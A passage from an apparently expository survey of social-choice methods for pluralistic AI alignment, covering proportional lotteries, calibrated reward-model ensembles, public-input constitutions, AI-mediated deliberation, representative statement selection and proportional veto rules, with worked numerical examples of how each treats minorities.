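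| Task | Proportional method | DPO | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | 0.09 | 0.00 | at least 0.10 |
| Pupil or doctoral student | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Friendly or unfriendly | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The method scored higher than DPO on every task, but a model that made no use of anyone's preferences would have scored higher than both. The ceilings are exact when there are only two kinds of answer, so in theory the method should have scored 1 on the last two tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute the unclear results there partly to GPT-4.1, which sometimes made mistakes when sorting the answers into groups. The mathematics is sound, but these experiments don't show that the method can make a language model's answers proportional to the population.

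A model can also match a population more closely on average without representing the differences within it. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports this result for cultural fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a particular culture. It also reports that models associated variation in attitudes with the wrong groups.

### Several reward models that disagree

Another approach uses several reward models to represent disagreement among people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives each reward model a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two replies, the models that score the first higher have a combined weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer reply a to reply c, the models that score a above c must have 70% of the total weight. The developer trains one language model on each reward model,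 then picks one of these language models at random to write each answer, with probability proportional to its reward model's weight.

The method needs several people's votes on each comparison, but not their group memberships or even a record of which answers came from the same person. The developer fits the first reward model to the vote shares, fits the next one to the remaining errors, adjusts the weights, and repeats.

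Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed does not depend on population size. If the developer accepts an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ between the models' split and the people's, a number of models proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. This can be shown by drawing $k$ people at random and giving each a reward model. On a comparison where a share $p$ of people prefer the first reply, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With twenty-five models, the expected squared error is therefore at most 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points.

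That average can hide the omission of a small group's view. If 5% of people disagree with everyone else on some comparisons, a set of models that omits their view has a squared error of only 0.0025 on those comparisons.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove outliers while keeping the set of reward models fairly well calibrated. They want to exclude extreme views that most people would reject, but they define an outlier only by how often it disagrees with the population. Suppose a tenth of people disagree with the rest about everything. A reward model for the majority disagrees with a random person 10% of the time, and one for the minority 90% of the time. If the cut-off is five times the lowest possible rate of disagreement, or 50%, the minority's model is an outlier whether its views are dangerous or just rare.

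In experiments on four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single model could. However, in this comparison a single model had to back one side completely, which gives it a squared error of at least 0.09 on a 70–30 split. Two exactly opposite reward models with equal weights would predict a 50–50 split on every prompt, and their error on the same 70–30 split would be only 0.04. Beating the single model is therefore weak evidence that a set has learned what different people want. Better evidence comes from a separate test in which the models in each set ranked the same replies differently.

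Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee anyone their first choice, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. Profile two has the same pairwise table as the running example, so reward models copied from the people in profile two would be perfectly calibrated for the running example too. Yet none of those models would ever choose c, the option that thirty people in the running example like best.

### Winning a share of decisions over time

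A lottery gives each option its share only on average, so in ten draws from the running example, there is about a 3% chance that c is never chosen. A developer can avoid this by keeping track of who has won so far. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) study rules that do this for a series of decisions in which people say which options they approve of. If 30% of people agree on every question, they should approve of at least 30% of the decisions.

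One such rule, the Method of Equal Shares, gives each person one unit of virtual money. With a hundred people and ten questions, each decision costs ten units, and the people who approve of the chosen option pay for it. At each step, the rule picks the option whose supporters can buy it with the smallest contribution per person. A persistent minority of thirty people has 30 units, enough for three decisions, whereas majority voting would give it none.

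This rule can fail a group whose members agree only on the early questions. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, seventy people agree on all ten questions, while the other thirty agree on the first seven but each want something different on the last three. The seventy can always pay less per person, so they win the first seven decisions and run out of money. The thirty still have all their money, but they no longer agree on anything to buy. Most ways of settling the last three questions then favour the seventy again.

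Sequential Phragmén, a rule adapted from a nineteenth-century proposal for the Swedish parliament, handles this case better. Each decision adds one unit of load, divided among the supporters of the chosen option, and the rule picks the option that keeps the highest total load on any of its supporters as low as possible. The thirty would win the third and sixth decisions. Chandak and colleagues prove that this rule gives a group a number of wins based on its size multiplied by the share of questions on which it agrees, here 30% of 70%, or two decisions out of ten after rounding down. However, a win may please only some of the group's members. The rule can be applied without knowing how many questions will follow, which suits a language model.

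Because these rules use approvals, they can also find compromises. Everyone in the running example approves of b, so Sequential Phragmén would choose it every time. But no proportional rule of this kind can always prevent people from gaining by misreporting their approvals. If the seventy pretend to approve only of a, they get a in seven of ten decisions, and the other three go to b or c, since the thirty approve of both. If ties are broken at random, the seventy's average value rises from 8 to 8.2, while the thirty's falls from 8 to 2.7.

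Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on simulated decisions for self-driving cars, not on a language model's answers. They used the Moral Machine data to train a preference model for each of 197 countries, and each model voted on 100 dilemmas chosen to produce disagreement. A single model trained on equal numbers of responses from every country made the same choice as simple vote-counting in 84% of cases. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly and left the less satisfied countries better off. This is evidence that balanced training data doesn't produce balanced decisions. But because each country was represented by one model, the experiment could not show what happened to minorities within countries.

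Some systems must apply the same fixed weights to every decision, so they can't keep track of past wins. For these systems, *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain average of people's preference vectors with the angular mean, the vector with the smallest total squared angle to everyone's vectors, weighted by group size. With a 70% majority and a 30% minority, the angular mean lies 30% of the way from the majority's vector to the minority's, so the minority wins 30% of the disputes. Under plain averaging, the minority would win only 13% if the two vectors were 150 degrees apart.

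Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, each group agrees with at least its proportional share of the resulting pairwise rankings, provided the options are spread evenly in all directions. This general guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it also counts pairs on which the groups already agree. Two groups whose vectors are 90 degrees apart agree on half of all pairs, so a 30% minority could lose every dispute and still agree with more than its share of the rankings.

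The choice of average made almost no difference on the original data about self-driving cars, kidney allocation and food donations, because participants' preferences were similar. When Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features that divided people most, the worst-served person in the kidney data got 0.3 times their proportional share under the plain average and 3.3 times under the angular mean. But the angular mean does not stop groups from exaggerating their preferences. If the two groups' vectors are 90 degrees apart, a 70% majority can cancel the minority's influence by tilting its reported vector about 39 degrees further from the minority's.

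### When a compromise is better than a fair share

The main objection to dividing answers proportionally is that everyone may prefer a compromise. The table compares the policies on the running example.

| Policy | Share of a, b, c | Average value to each of the 70 | Average value to each of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 100%, 0%, 0% | 10 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 70%, 0%, 30% | 7 | 3 |
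| Kim and colleagues | 54%, 23%, 23% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Always b | 0%, 100%, 0% | 8 | 8 |

Both groups would rather get b every time than a proportional split between a and c. Random dictatorship doesn't account for this because it ignores second choices. Kim and colleagues' policy is slightly better for both groups, but only by accident. It gives b some of the answers because the pairwise table is consistent with thirty people liking b best.

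Under random dictatorship, people could reach the compromise if all hundred named b as their favourite. But each of the seventy would then do slightly better by naming a, which would replace an 8 with a 10 in one draw out of a hundred, and each of the thirty would do better by naming c. Because people do best by naming their true favourite, they report honestly and don't reach the compromise.

A developer could use the lottery only as a fallback, and give b whenever both groups prefer it to their lottery shares. In the running example they would, since 8 is more than either 7 or 3. If everyone valued b at 6, the seventy would refuse and the lottery would go ahead. This keeps the minority's lottery share as a guaranteed minimum, but the developer would need to know how strongly people feel, and the seventy could understate how much they like b. Where no compromise exists, the objection is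 much weaker, because the lottery gives the minority 3 rather than 0.

Proportional shares also offer little protection when a single bad answer can do serious harm. If 5% of people favour a reply containing dangerous medical advice, a proportional model gives that advice 50,000 times in every million answers. A group's overall share also doesn't help a member who asks one important question. If one of the thirty asks for religious advice once, they have a 70% chance of getting answer a, which they value at 0. Keeping track of past wins doesn't solve this, because it balances the number of decisions without accounting for the harm each one causes.

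Proportional division also gives hateful views a share of the answers. A view held by 2% of the population supplies one answer in fifty. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on highly contested issues, but those are often the issues on which a minority most needs its view represented. A developer can remove harmful replies before the draw, provided that it selects them for harm. Removing replies because they are unpopular would also exclude the views of harmless minorities.

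## Choosing shared principles from public input

Rules that divide a model's answers in proportion require data on each group's favourite reply to every prompt. A developer can instead ask the public for general principles, such as that a model should be respectful, and train the model to follow them on any prompt. People disagree about principles too, so the developer needs a way to choose among them. The developer can keep only the principles that every opinion group accepts, or keep a set that includes every sizeable group's view.

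### Keeping what every group accepts

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model judges replies against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and the developer trains on those judgments. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write the constitution. They recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company didn't track. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

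The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training on principles could not satisfy, which left 275 statements. Software placed each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, and k-means clustering divided the map into two opinion groups. The published group sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than the number of participants, but one group was almost twice as large as the other.

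Each statement then received a group-aware consensus score, which multiplies the rates of agreement in the groups:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. If both groups agree with a statement equally often, agreement in each must reach about 85% for it to pass. If one group is unanimous, the other must still reach 72.3%.

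The table shows how the score treats some possible results when the groups make up 70% and 30% of the population.

| Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% agree | 30% agree | 75.5% agree | 0.285 |
| 30% agree | 95% agree | 49.5% agree | 0.285 |
| 60% agree, 40% pass | 100% agree | 72% agree | 0.60 |
| 80% agree | 80% agree | 80% agree | 0.64 |
| 90% agree | 85% agree | 88.5% agree | 0.765 |

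Only the statement in the last row would enter the constitution. In the first row, the smaller group keeps out a principle that three quarters of the population supports, which is more protection than a majority vote would give it. But the score is the same when the figures are swapped, so the larger group can also keep out a principle that the smaller one needs. In the third row, the principle fails even though nobody in the larger group objects to it and many of them have no opinion.

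The score therefore suits a minority that fears what a model might be told to do much better than one that needs the model to do something it wouldn't otherwise do. In the running example, a principle recommending reply a or reply c would score 0, and one recommending the compromise b would score 1. If nobody proposes b, the constitution will have no principle on the question, and the model's reply will depend on the rest of its training. For Huang and colleagues' models, that training included ordinary human comparisons of replies, which tend to favour the majority.

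A small group has no such power if the clustering places it inside a larger one. If a minority making up 5% of the population falls within the larger of the two groups and rejects a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores above 0.9. If everyone in the smaller group agrees with a statement, it can pass with more than a quarter of the larger group opposed, or about 18% of all participants. An average statement also received at most about 139 votes, so a 5% minority would have cast only about seven of them.

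Multiplication also makes the score depend on how many clusters the software finds. If 90% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.72. Splitting the larger group into two clusters with identical views counts its agreement twice and lowers the score to 0.65, so a majority gains more power to block statements when it is split into several groups. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) avoid this by using the level of agreement in the least supportive group as the score, which stays at 80% however many times a group is split this way. They kept a statement if more than 75% of people supported it overall and more than 66% did in every group they checked. The fourth row of the table would pass this test, but the first two would fail.

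### What the cut-off removed

Huang and colleagues report that some statements, such as "AI should be an ordained minister", failed because few people liked them. Two others failed because the groups disagreed about them. One would have had the AI put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other would have had it put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The trained model still has to answer questions where those two principles conflict, but neither group's view guides it.

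Three of the researchers' own starting statements asked the AI to respect non-Western perspectives, to "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" and to rectify historical injustices. None of the three appears in the final constitution of 75 principles. Huang and colleagues do not explain why each one failed, so it isn't clear whether one group blocked them or neither supported them strongly. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, and the public one has none. The researchers did not ask the people those principles were meant to protect, because most of those people live outside the United States.

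Principles of equal treatment received much more support. The public constitution includes principles against racism and sexism, for protection from discrimination, and for encouraging acceptance of people of all races, religions and sexual orientations. It also includes a principle that the model should be accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list did not. Participants therefore supported a principle for one particular disadvantaged group, at least when it involved accommodation without ranking that group's needs above other people's.

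High agreement can also come from vague wording. The constitution includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and asks for replies that are "most acceptable" and "most worthwhile". The seventy and the thirty in the running example could all endorse those principles and still favour different replies. Konya and colleagues object that judging replies by such a principle is itself a moral decision, so power moves from the public to the person or system that applies the principle.

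Their remedy is to ask the public about goals and have experts write precise rules for reaching them. In a project on mental health conversations, they consulted about 600 members of the public and seven mental health experts. The final sets of goals had 96% to 98% support overall and at least 92% in every group they checked, including religious, ethnic and political party groups. An earlier project that asked people to approve a policy had reached only 76%. This approach makes sense when people share a goal and disagree about what works. It would not help with the religious question in the running example, because the two communities want different things and no expert can settle it.

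Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution did about as well as the other in language and mathematics, and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with an especially large improvement for disability. This suggests that public input need not come at the expense of disadvantaged groups. On a survey of political opinions, however, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer more often, and a refusal doesn't represent any group's views.

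The researchers did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles. For privacy reasons, they chose not to break down the votes by demographic group. The study therefore shows that a developer can train a working model on principles from the public, but not that minority participants preferred the resulting model.

### Preferences shared across a crowd

OpenAI used public input to revise its existing Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All participants could read English. Each saw between five and twenty prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four replies to each, and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed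 with the Spec-based ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

That average could hide a persistent minority. Agreement would average 80% if three quarters of people agreed with the Spec 90% of the time and the rest only half the time. OpenAI has each participant's rankings of several prompts, so it could check for such a minority, but the published results give only averages by topic.

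OpenAI chose to act on preferences "shared across the crowd". Researchers and a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements with the Spec, then proposed changes. Staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The automated version of this process tested whether a proposed change brought the Spec closer to participants' rankings overall. A change that pleases a large group can pass that test even if it makes things worse for a small one. OpenAI acknowledged that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone" and left disagreement among participants to future research.

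In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues at OpenAI published CoVal, a dataset that records the reasons behind such preferences. Participants ranked the replies to a prompt, then rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could write and rate their own. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, even when they conflict. The core version keeps up to four criteria per prompt. A language model, with human review, builds the core version by merging criteria that repeat each other and picking compatible ones with the highest average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

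One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. The full version has 13 criteria. The core version keeps these four:

- a neutral and culturally sensitive tone
- factual, cited economic advantages
- some mention of how polygyny affects gender equality
- simple analogies that explain the economics

The dropped criteria include one asking for the Islamic context that explains why people accept the practice and one asking the model to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. Both had positive average ratings. A devout Muslim reader and a feminist critic of polygyny might each find the core version thin, though it still mentions equality, which addresses part of the critic's concern. The two criteria were lost partly because they conflicted with another participant's request for no moral or religious commentary,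 but that conflict doesn't explain why the request for analogies survived instead.

A criterion may also lack support because nobody else saw it. Participants rated the criteria they wrote, but the researchers didn't show those criteria to anyone else. If one person from a small community writes a criterion that the whole community would endorse, the dataset records only one supporter.

Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions by having 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. Scores from the core criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on 76% of pairs, compared with 75% for the full set. They conclude that the core keeps most of the useful information, which is true for predicting the crowd's ranking. But removing a criterion that matters only to a small group would hardly change how well the scores match an average ranking, so this test can't show what minorities lost.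 The full version keeps the evidence needed for other methods, and researchers have since used CoVal to test veto rules.

### Writing a statement that more people can accept

A consensus filter can only choose among statements that somebody has proposed. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built at Google DeepMind that writes new ones. The Habermas Machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

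The system works with small groups, usually of five people. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. Participants then rank the leading statements and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these criticisms to draft a revised version.

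Across the experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the system's statements to those of trained human mediators 56% of the time, and the revised statements to the first drafts in about two thirds of cases. Outside judges thought the system captured the majority's view better than the human mediators did, but found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

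Tessler and colleagues also used numerical representations of the texts to measure how much each side's opinions contributed to the group statement. According to a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised statements gave minority views more than their share. This is striking because the system aims for broad approval. Dissenters probably have more to criticise in a first draft, so a revision based on criticisms would move towards their views.

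The voting rule is unlikely to be the cause. The 2026 follow-up names the Schulze method as an example of the rule, and that method always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it would choose a in the running example. The minority's protection comes from the drafting stage, where the system can produce compromises that a majority also likes. The follow-up notes that a developer could replace the voting rule with one that gives minorities more weight, and that a rule considering only the most dissatisfied participant was tried in a predecessor of the system.

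The experiments provide little evidence about small minorities. In a group of five, one dissenter makes up 20%, and most randomly chosen groups of that size would include nobody from a 5% minority. Support for the majority position also rose after deliberation. Members of the minority may have found the majority's reasons convincing, or they may have given way to a well-written statement, and the change in reported opinion doesn't show which happened. People who give way on every question would still be a persistent minority, even if each statement mentioned their concerns.

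Critics have questioned what AI-assisted deliberation should aim for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, because Habermas did not hold that discussion should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of objective, training data and voting rule builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the Communications of the ACM website, holds that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation.

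These objections matter for minorities because participants write privately to the system and don't debate one another. A member of the majority can approve a statement that mentions a minority's concerns without having to answer the people who hold them. But writing privately also protects dissenters from interruption and social pressure. In the experiments, groups became less divided when they used the system, but not when members exchanged opinions directly.

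### A statement for every sizeable group

A developer can choose a set of statements that represents the disagreement instead of looking for agreement. The basic requirement, called justified representation, comes from the theory of committee elections. Suppose $n$ people each approve of some statements and the set has room for $k$ statements. The set has justified representation if every group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve of the same statement includes someone who approves of a statement in the set.

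With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who share a view have a claim, but a group of 15 does not. Allowing seven statements would lower the threshold to 14.3 people and give the group of 15 a claim, but it would also make the list longer.

Justified representation is a weak guarantee. A set of statements can meet it even if only one member of a group of 20 approves of a chosen statement and the other 19 approve of none. It also doesn't require more statements for a more common view. If 80 people hold one view and 20 hold the opposite one, the set needs only one statement for each view, and the other three places can go to statements that nobody approves of.

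Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, propose a stricter form, balanced justified representation. Each person is assigned to one statement, written $\omega(i)$ for person $i$, and every statement represents an equal number of people, up to rounding. If $u_i$ is the value person $i$ gives to a statement, there must be no group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people, alternative statement $\alpha$ and threshold $\theta$ for which

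$$u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \;\;\text{and}\;\; u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

If all members of a group large enough to deserve a statement value some statement at or above a given level, at least one of them must be assigned a statement they value that highly. With 80 people on one side and 20 on the other, this requires four statements for the larger side and one for the smaller.

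Fish and colleagues deliberately base each person's claim on a single statement that captures their whole view. They explain that letting people count partial agreement with several statements would produce a list of vague and inoffensive ones. Many principles in the public constitution have this weakness.

#### How the method finds the statements

No one can vote on every statement that could be written, so Fish and colleagues use a language model to answer two kinds of query. For a discriminative query, the model predicts how much a given person would value a given statement. For a generative query, the model is given a set of people and a number $r$, and the task is to find the statement that maximizes the $r$-th highest value among them. If $r$ equals the size of the set, the result is a statement that even the least satisfied member can accept. If $r$ is small, the result can be a statement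 that only a few people love.

To choose five statements for 100 people, the method looks for the statement and group of 20 people for which the group's least satisfied member values the statement most. It adds that statement to the list, sets aside those 20 people, and repeats the process with the rest. In the running example, the first four rounds would produce three statements for a and one for c, leaving ten of the seventy and ten of the thirty. Neither side could fill a group of 20 alone, so the last statement would be b, which all 20 remaining people value at 8.

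A list of five statements for b would not satisfy the balanced requirement, even though b gives everyone 8, because the seventy people who value a at 10 are more than enough to claim a statement. A longer list therefore favours distinct views over compromises. If the list has room for only one statement, the method selects the one with the highest minimum rating across all hundred people, which is b, as under the max-min rule.

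Fish and colleagues prove that this method always achieves balanced justified representation, compared with every possible statement, if the language model answers both kinds of query perfectly. However, a generative query may have to include information about everyone, and a language model can read only a limited amount at once. If each query can cover at most an eighth of the population, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the population. In practice, opinions usually follow patterns, and Fish and colleagues prove that random samples are enough when they do. The necessary sample size depends on how complex the opinions are and how long the list is, but not on the size of the population.

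#### What the studies found

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to write about abortion and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. A second group of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

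Asking GPT-4o for five representative statements in a single prompt worked almost as well as the more elaborate method, with 78 people in the top two categories and three below "well". Fish and colleagues also searched for groups with a complaint about either list, using the statements from each list as alternatives to the other. The largest group with a complaint had five people for the elaborate method's list and nine for the single-prompt list, while a violation required 20.

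The five people who complained felt that a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases captured their view exceptionally well, and they rated their assigned statement lower. A group of five falls below the threshold for a guaranteed place on the list, so the list can omit their view and still count as fully representative.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so each person in effect controls an equal share of the words. With 100 people and 100 words, a group of 15 can claim a 15-word statement, which it could not do if the list were limited to five statements of any length. This helps small groups that can express their view briefly. It also keeps the list from overrepresenting them. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, justified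 representation alone allows two statements of equal length. Adding the balance requirement gives nine tenths of the words to the larger side.

The sequel's guarantee also allows for mistakes by the language model. Suppose the statements it writes attract at least a share $\gamma$ of the support that the best possible statement would, and it searches as if the length limit were a fraction $\mu$ of the real one. A group then needs to be $1/(\gamma\mu)$ times as large for the guarantee to cover it. With $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\mu = 0.9$, a group that would otherwise need 15 people needs 21. Errors in predicting people's ratings weaken the guarantee further, because it then covers only groups that prefer the alternative by a wide margin. These errors may be larger for small groups if the language model has less information about their views.

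Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on suggestions from 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with a single prompt to GPT-4o that included everyone's text. The table shows the share of sampled alternative statements that a large enough group would have had grounds to demand, so lower is better.

| Dataset | PROSE | Single prompt |
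|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 19% | 65% |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 14% | 36% |
| Obesity | 10% | 39% |
| Bowling Green | 5% | 13% |

PROSE also did better than the single prompt for less satisfied people. On a scale from 1 to 6, the 25th-percentile rating was about 3 for PROSE and about 2 for the single prompt. These results are less convincing than the abortion study's, because GPT-4o predicted everyone's ratings and no person judged the statements. PROSE still left some groups with a valid complaint in every dataset.

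### From a set of statements to one model

A representative list describes a divided population well, but it doesn't specify what a model should do when the statements conflict. The rejected principles about individual liberty and the common good might both belong on such a list, but the developer would still have to decide which one the model should follow.

Training on the list as a constitution could undo the guarantee. Suppose a developer uses the five statements from the running example, three for a, one for b and one for c, and applies each to a fifth of the comparisons. Reply a would win about 60% of its comparisons with b and about 70% of those with c. A reward model fitted to the results would rank a first, and further training would make reply a the usual answer. The thirty would have a statement in the constitution but almost no influence on the replies. To preserve their share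 of influence, the developer could draw one statement at random for each conversation and follow it throughout, or train the model to present all the views on the list. OpenAI also mentions the possibility of several sets of default behaviour that reflect different value systems.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that methods of this kind should guide decisions but never bind them. In their view, a population has no single will independent of the procedure used to measure it, so every result depends on the designers' choices. The examples above support this point. The number of clusters, the cut-off score and the length of the list each determine whether a particular minority gets a say, and a developer can change any of them without consulting anyone.

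Treating the results as advice also has a drawback for minorities, because it leaves the final decision with the developer. OpenAI's staff could set aside proposals that participants supported, and Huang and colleagues decided how many principles to keep. A company might restore a protection that the vote removed, such as respect for non-Western perspectives, but these methods would not require it to.

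## Giving a minority the power to block an outcome

A developer who consults the public can still set aside what a minority asked for. A voting rule can remove that discretion by giving every group the right to exclude some outcomes. The economist Hervé Moulin developed the best-known rule of this kind, the proportional veto, in 1981. It lets a group with a given share of the population exclude roughly the same share of the options. Group-aware consensus also lets a group block a statement, but only if the clustering software has found that group. Moulin's rule covers every possible set of people, so nobody has to identify the minorities in advance.

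### A veto in proportion to a group's size

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) describes a society in which 60 people rank three options in the order a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. Whether a or b is the better choice depends on what the options are. If they are candidates for president, b would face constant opposition from 60% of the public. If they are meeting times, choosing a leaves the hall half-empty, and if they are peace settlements, a is unlikely to end the fighting. The veto is meant for cases like the last two, where avoiding an intolerable result matters more than pleasing the most people.

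A group $S$ can block an option $x$ if its members all prefer the same large set of options to $x$. If $\mu(B_S(x))$ is that set's share of all the options and $n$ is the size of the population, the group can block $x$ when

$$\mu(B_S(x)) > 1 - \frac{|S|}{n}$$

A group of 40% can block an option only if its members agree that more than 60% of the options are better. The options that no group can block make up the proportional veto core.

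Under Moulin's rule with three replies, a group needs more than a third of the population to exclude one and more than two thirds to exclude two. Suppose the smaller community in the running example has 40 members. They exclude a, the other 60 exclude c, and the compromise, b, survives. With its usual 30 members, the smaller community falls short of a third and cannot exclude anything. The other 70 can exclude two replies, so they veto c and then the compromise, which they like less than a, leaving only a.

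The core always contains at least one option. To see why, suppose $n$ people face $n+1$ options, and each person in turn strikes off the remaining option they like least, a procedure Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978. One option survives. In any group of $k$ people, each member struck off something they liked less than the survivor, so the group can unanimously prefer at most $n-k$ of the $n+1$ options to it, which is slightly too few to block it. Moulin also showed that no rule can give groups more than a proportional veto without sometimes excluding every option.

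To block $x$, the members of a group must all prefer the same options to it, and this condition lets compromises survive. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) considers a version without this condition, in which each member must prefer enough options to $x$, but those options can differ between members. If one person ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, each excludes the other's favourite. Together they also exclude the compromise, b, because each prefers another option to it.

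A developer who has kept only a table of pairwise preference percentages can't run the proportional veto. In each population below, 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer a to c.

| Rankings | Last choices for a, b, c | Only surviving reply |
|---|---|---|
| 60 a, b, c; 40 c, b, a | 40, 0, 60 | b |
| 20 a, b, c; 40 a, c, b; 40 b, c, a | 40, 40, 20 | c |
| 20 a, b, c; 40 b, a, c; 40 c, a, b | 0, 40, 60 | a |

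Any of the three replies could be the only one that no group can block, and the table would be the same. With three replies, the developer could fix this by also asking people which reply they like least.

### Deciding what a society should consent to

A developer may only need to know which replies a model is allowed to give, rather than which single reply wins. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) calls this collective consent. Each person rates the options and marks the ones they accept, and the rule returns a set of any size, including none or all of them. The paper gives three reasons for leaving an option out: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a decisively better option exists.

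A simple approval threshold, such as half the population, addresses the first reason but not the second. Dong and colleagues measure a minority's protection by its veto power, which is the largest share of the options that a group of its size can force the rule to exclude, whatever everyone else reports. Under a majority threshold, any group smaller than half the population has no veto power.

The disapproval veto core keeps Moulin's formula but also requires every member of a blocking group to disapprove of the option being blocked. This fixes the problem in the running example, because the seventy approve of b and so can't block it.

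#### Why this rule and not another

Dong and colleagues prove that any rule meeting four conditions must exclude every option that the disapproval veto core excludes. It must also be possible under the rule to identify the groups responsible for each exclusion.

- If a united minority disapproves of every option and the majority has exactly opposite preferences, the minority can block its worst options up to its share of the population.
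- Whether a group can block an option depends only on the preferences of its own members.
- A group that can block an option can still do so if a member comes to prefer more options to it.
- A group that can block an option can still do so if a member starts to approve of other options.

The proof starts from the polarised population in the first condition and changes the members' preferences one person at a time until they match the real ones. The third and fourth conditions ensure that the group can still block the outcome at each step, and the second makes everyone else's preferences irrelevant.

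The theorem depends mostly on its first condition. A developer who thinks that a polarised minority deserves less than a proportional veto can reject that condition, and Dong and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for larger and smaller vetoes. The theorem still shows that anyone who accepts proportionality in that extreme case can't consistently abandon it in ordinary ones.

#### Spending a veto budget

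Another theorem in the paper describes the same rule as a game in which people spend tokens to remove options. In the running example, each of the hundred people could have one token, and removing one of the three replies could take 33⅓ tokens. A group that wants to remove a reply must also spend tokens to remove every other reply that at least one of its members likes no better. The rule excludes a reply if, for every spending plan that leaves it in place, some group of people who disapprove of it could do better by spending their own tokens differently. Doing better means improving the worst remaining reply for every member of the group, whatever the others do.

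Forty people can afford to remove a, but thirty can't. The rule can also accept options that hardly anyone likes, because people who dislike an option for different reasons may not agree on enough better ones. The approval-weighted veto core solves this by making unpopular options cheaper to remove. If $s_x$ people approve of option $x$, a group $S$ whose members all disapprove of it can block it when

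$$\frac{|S|}{s_x} > 1 - \mu(B_S(x))$$

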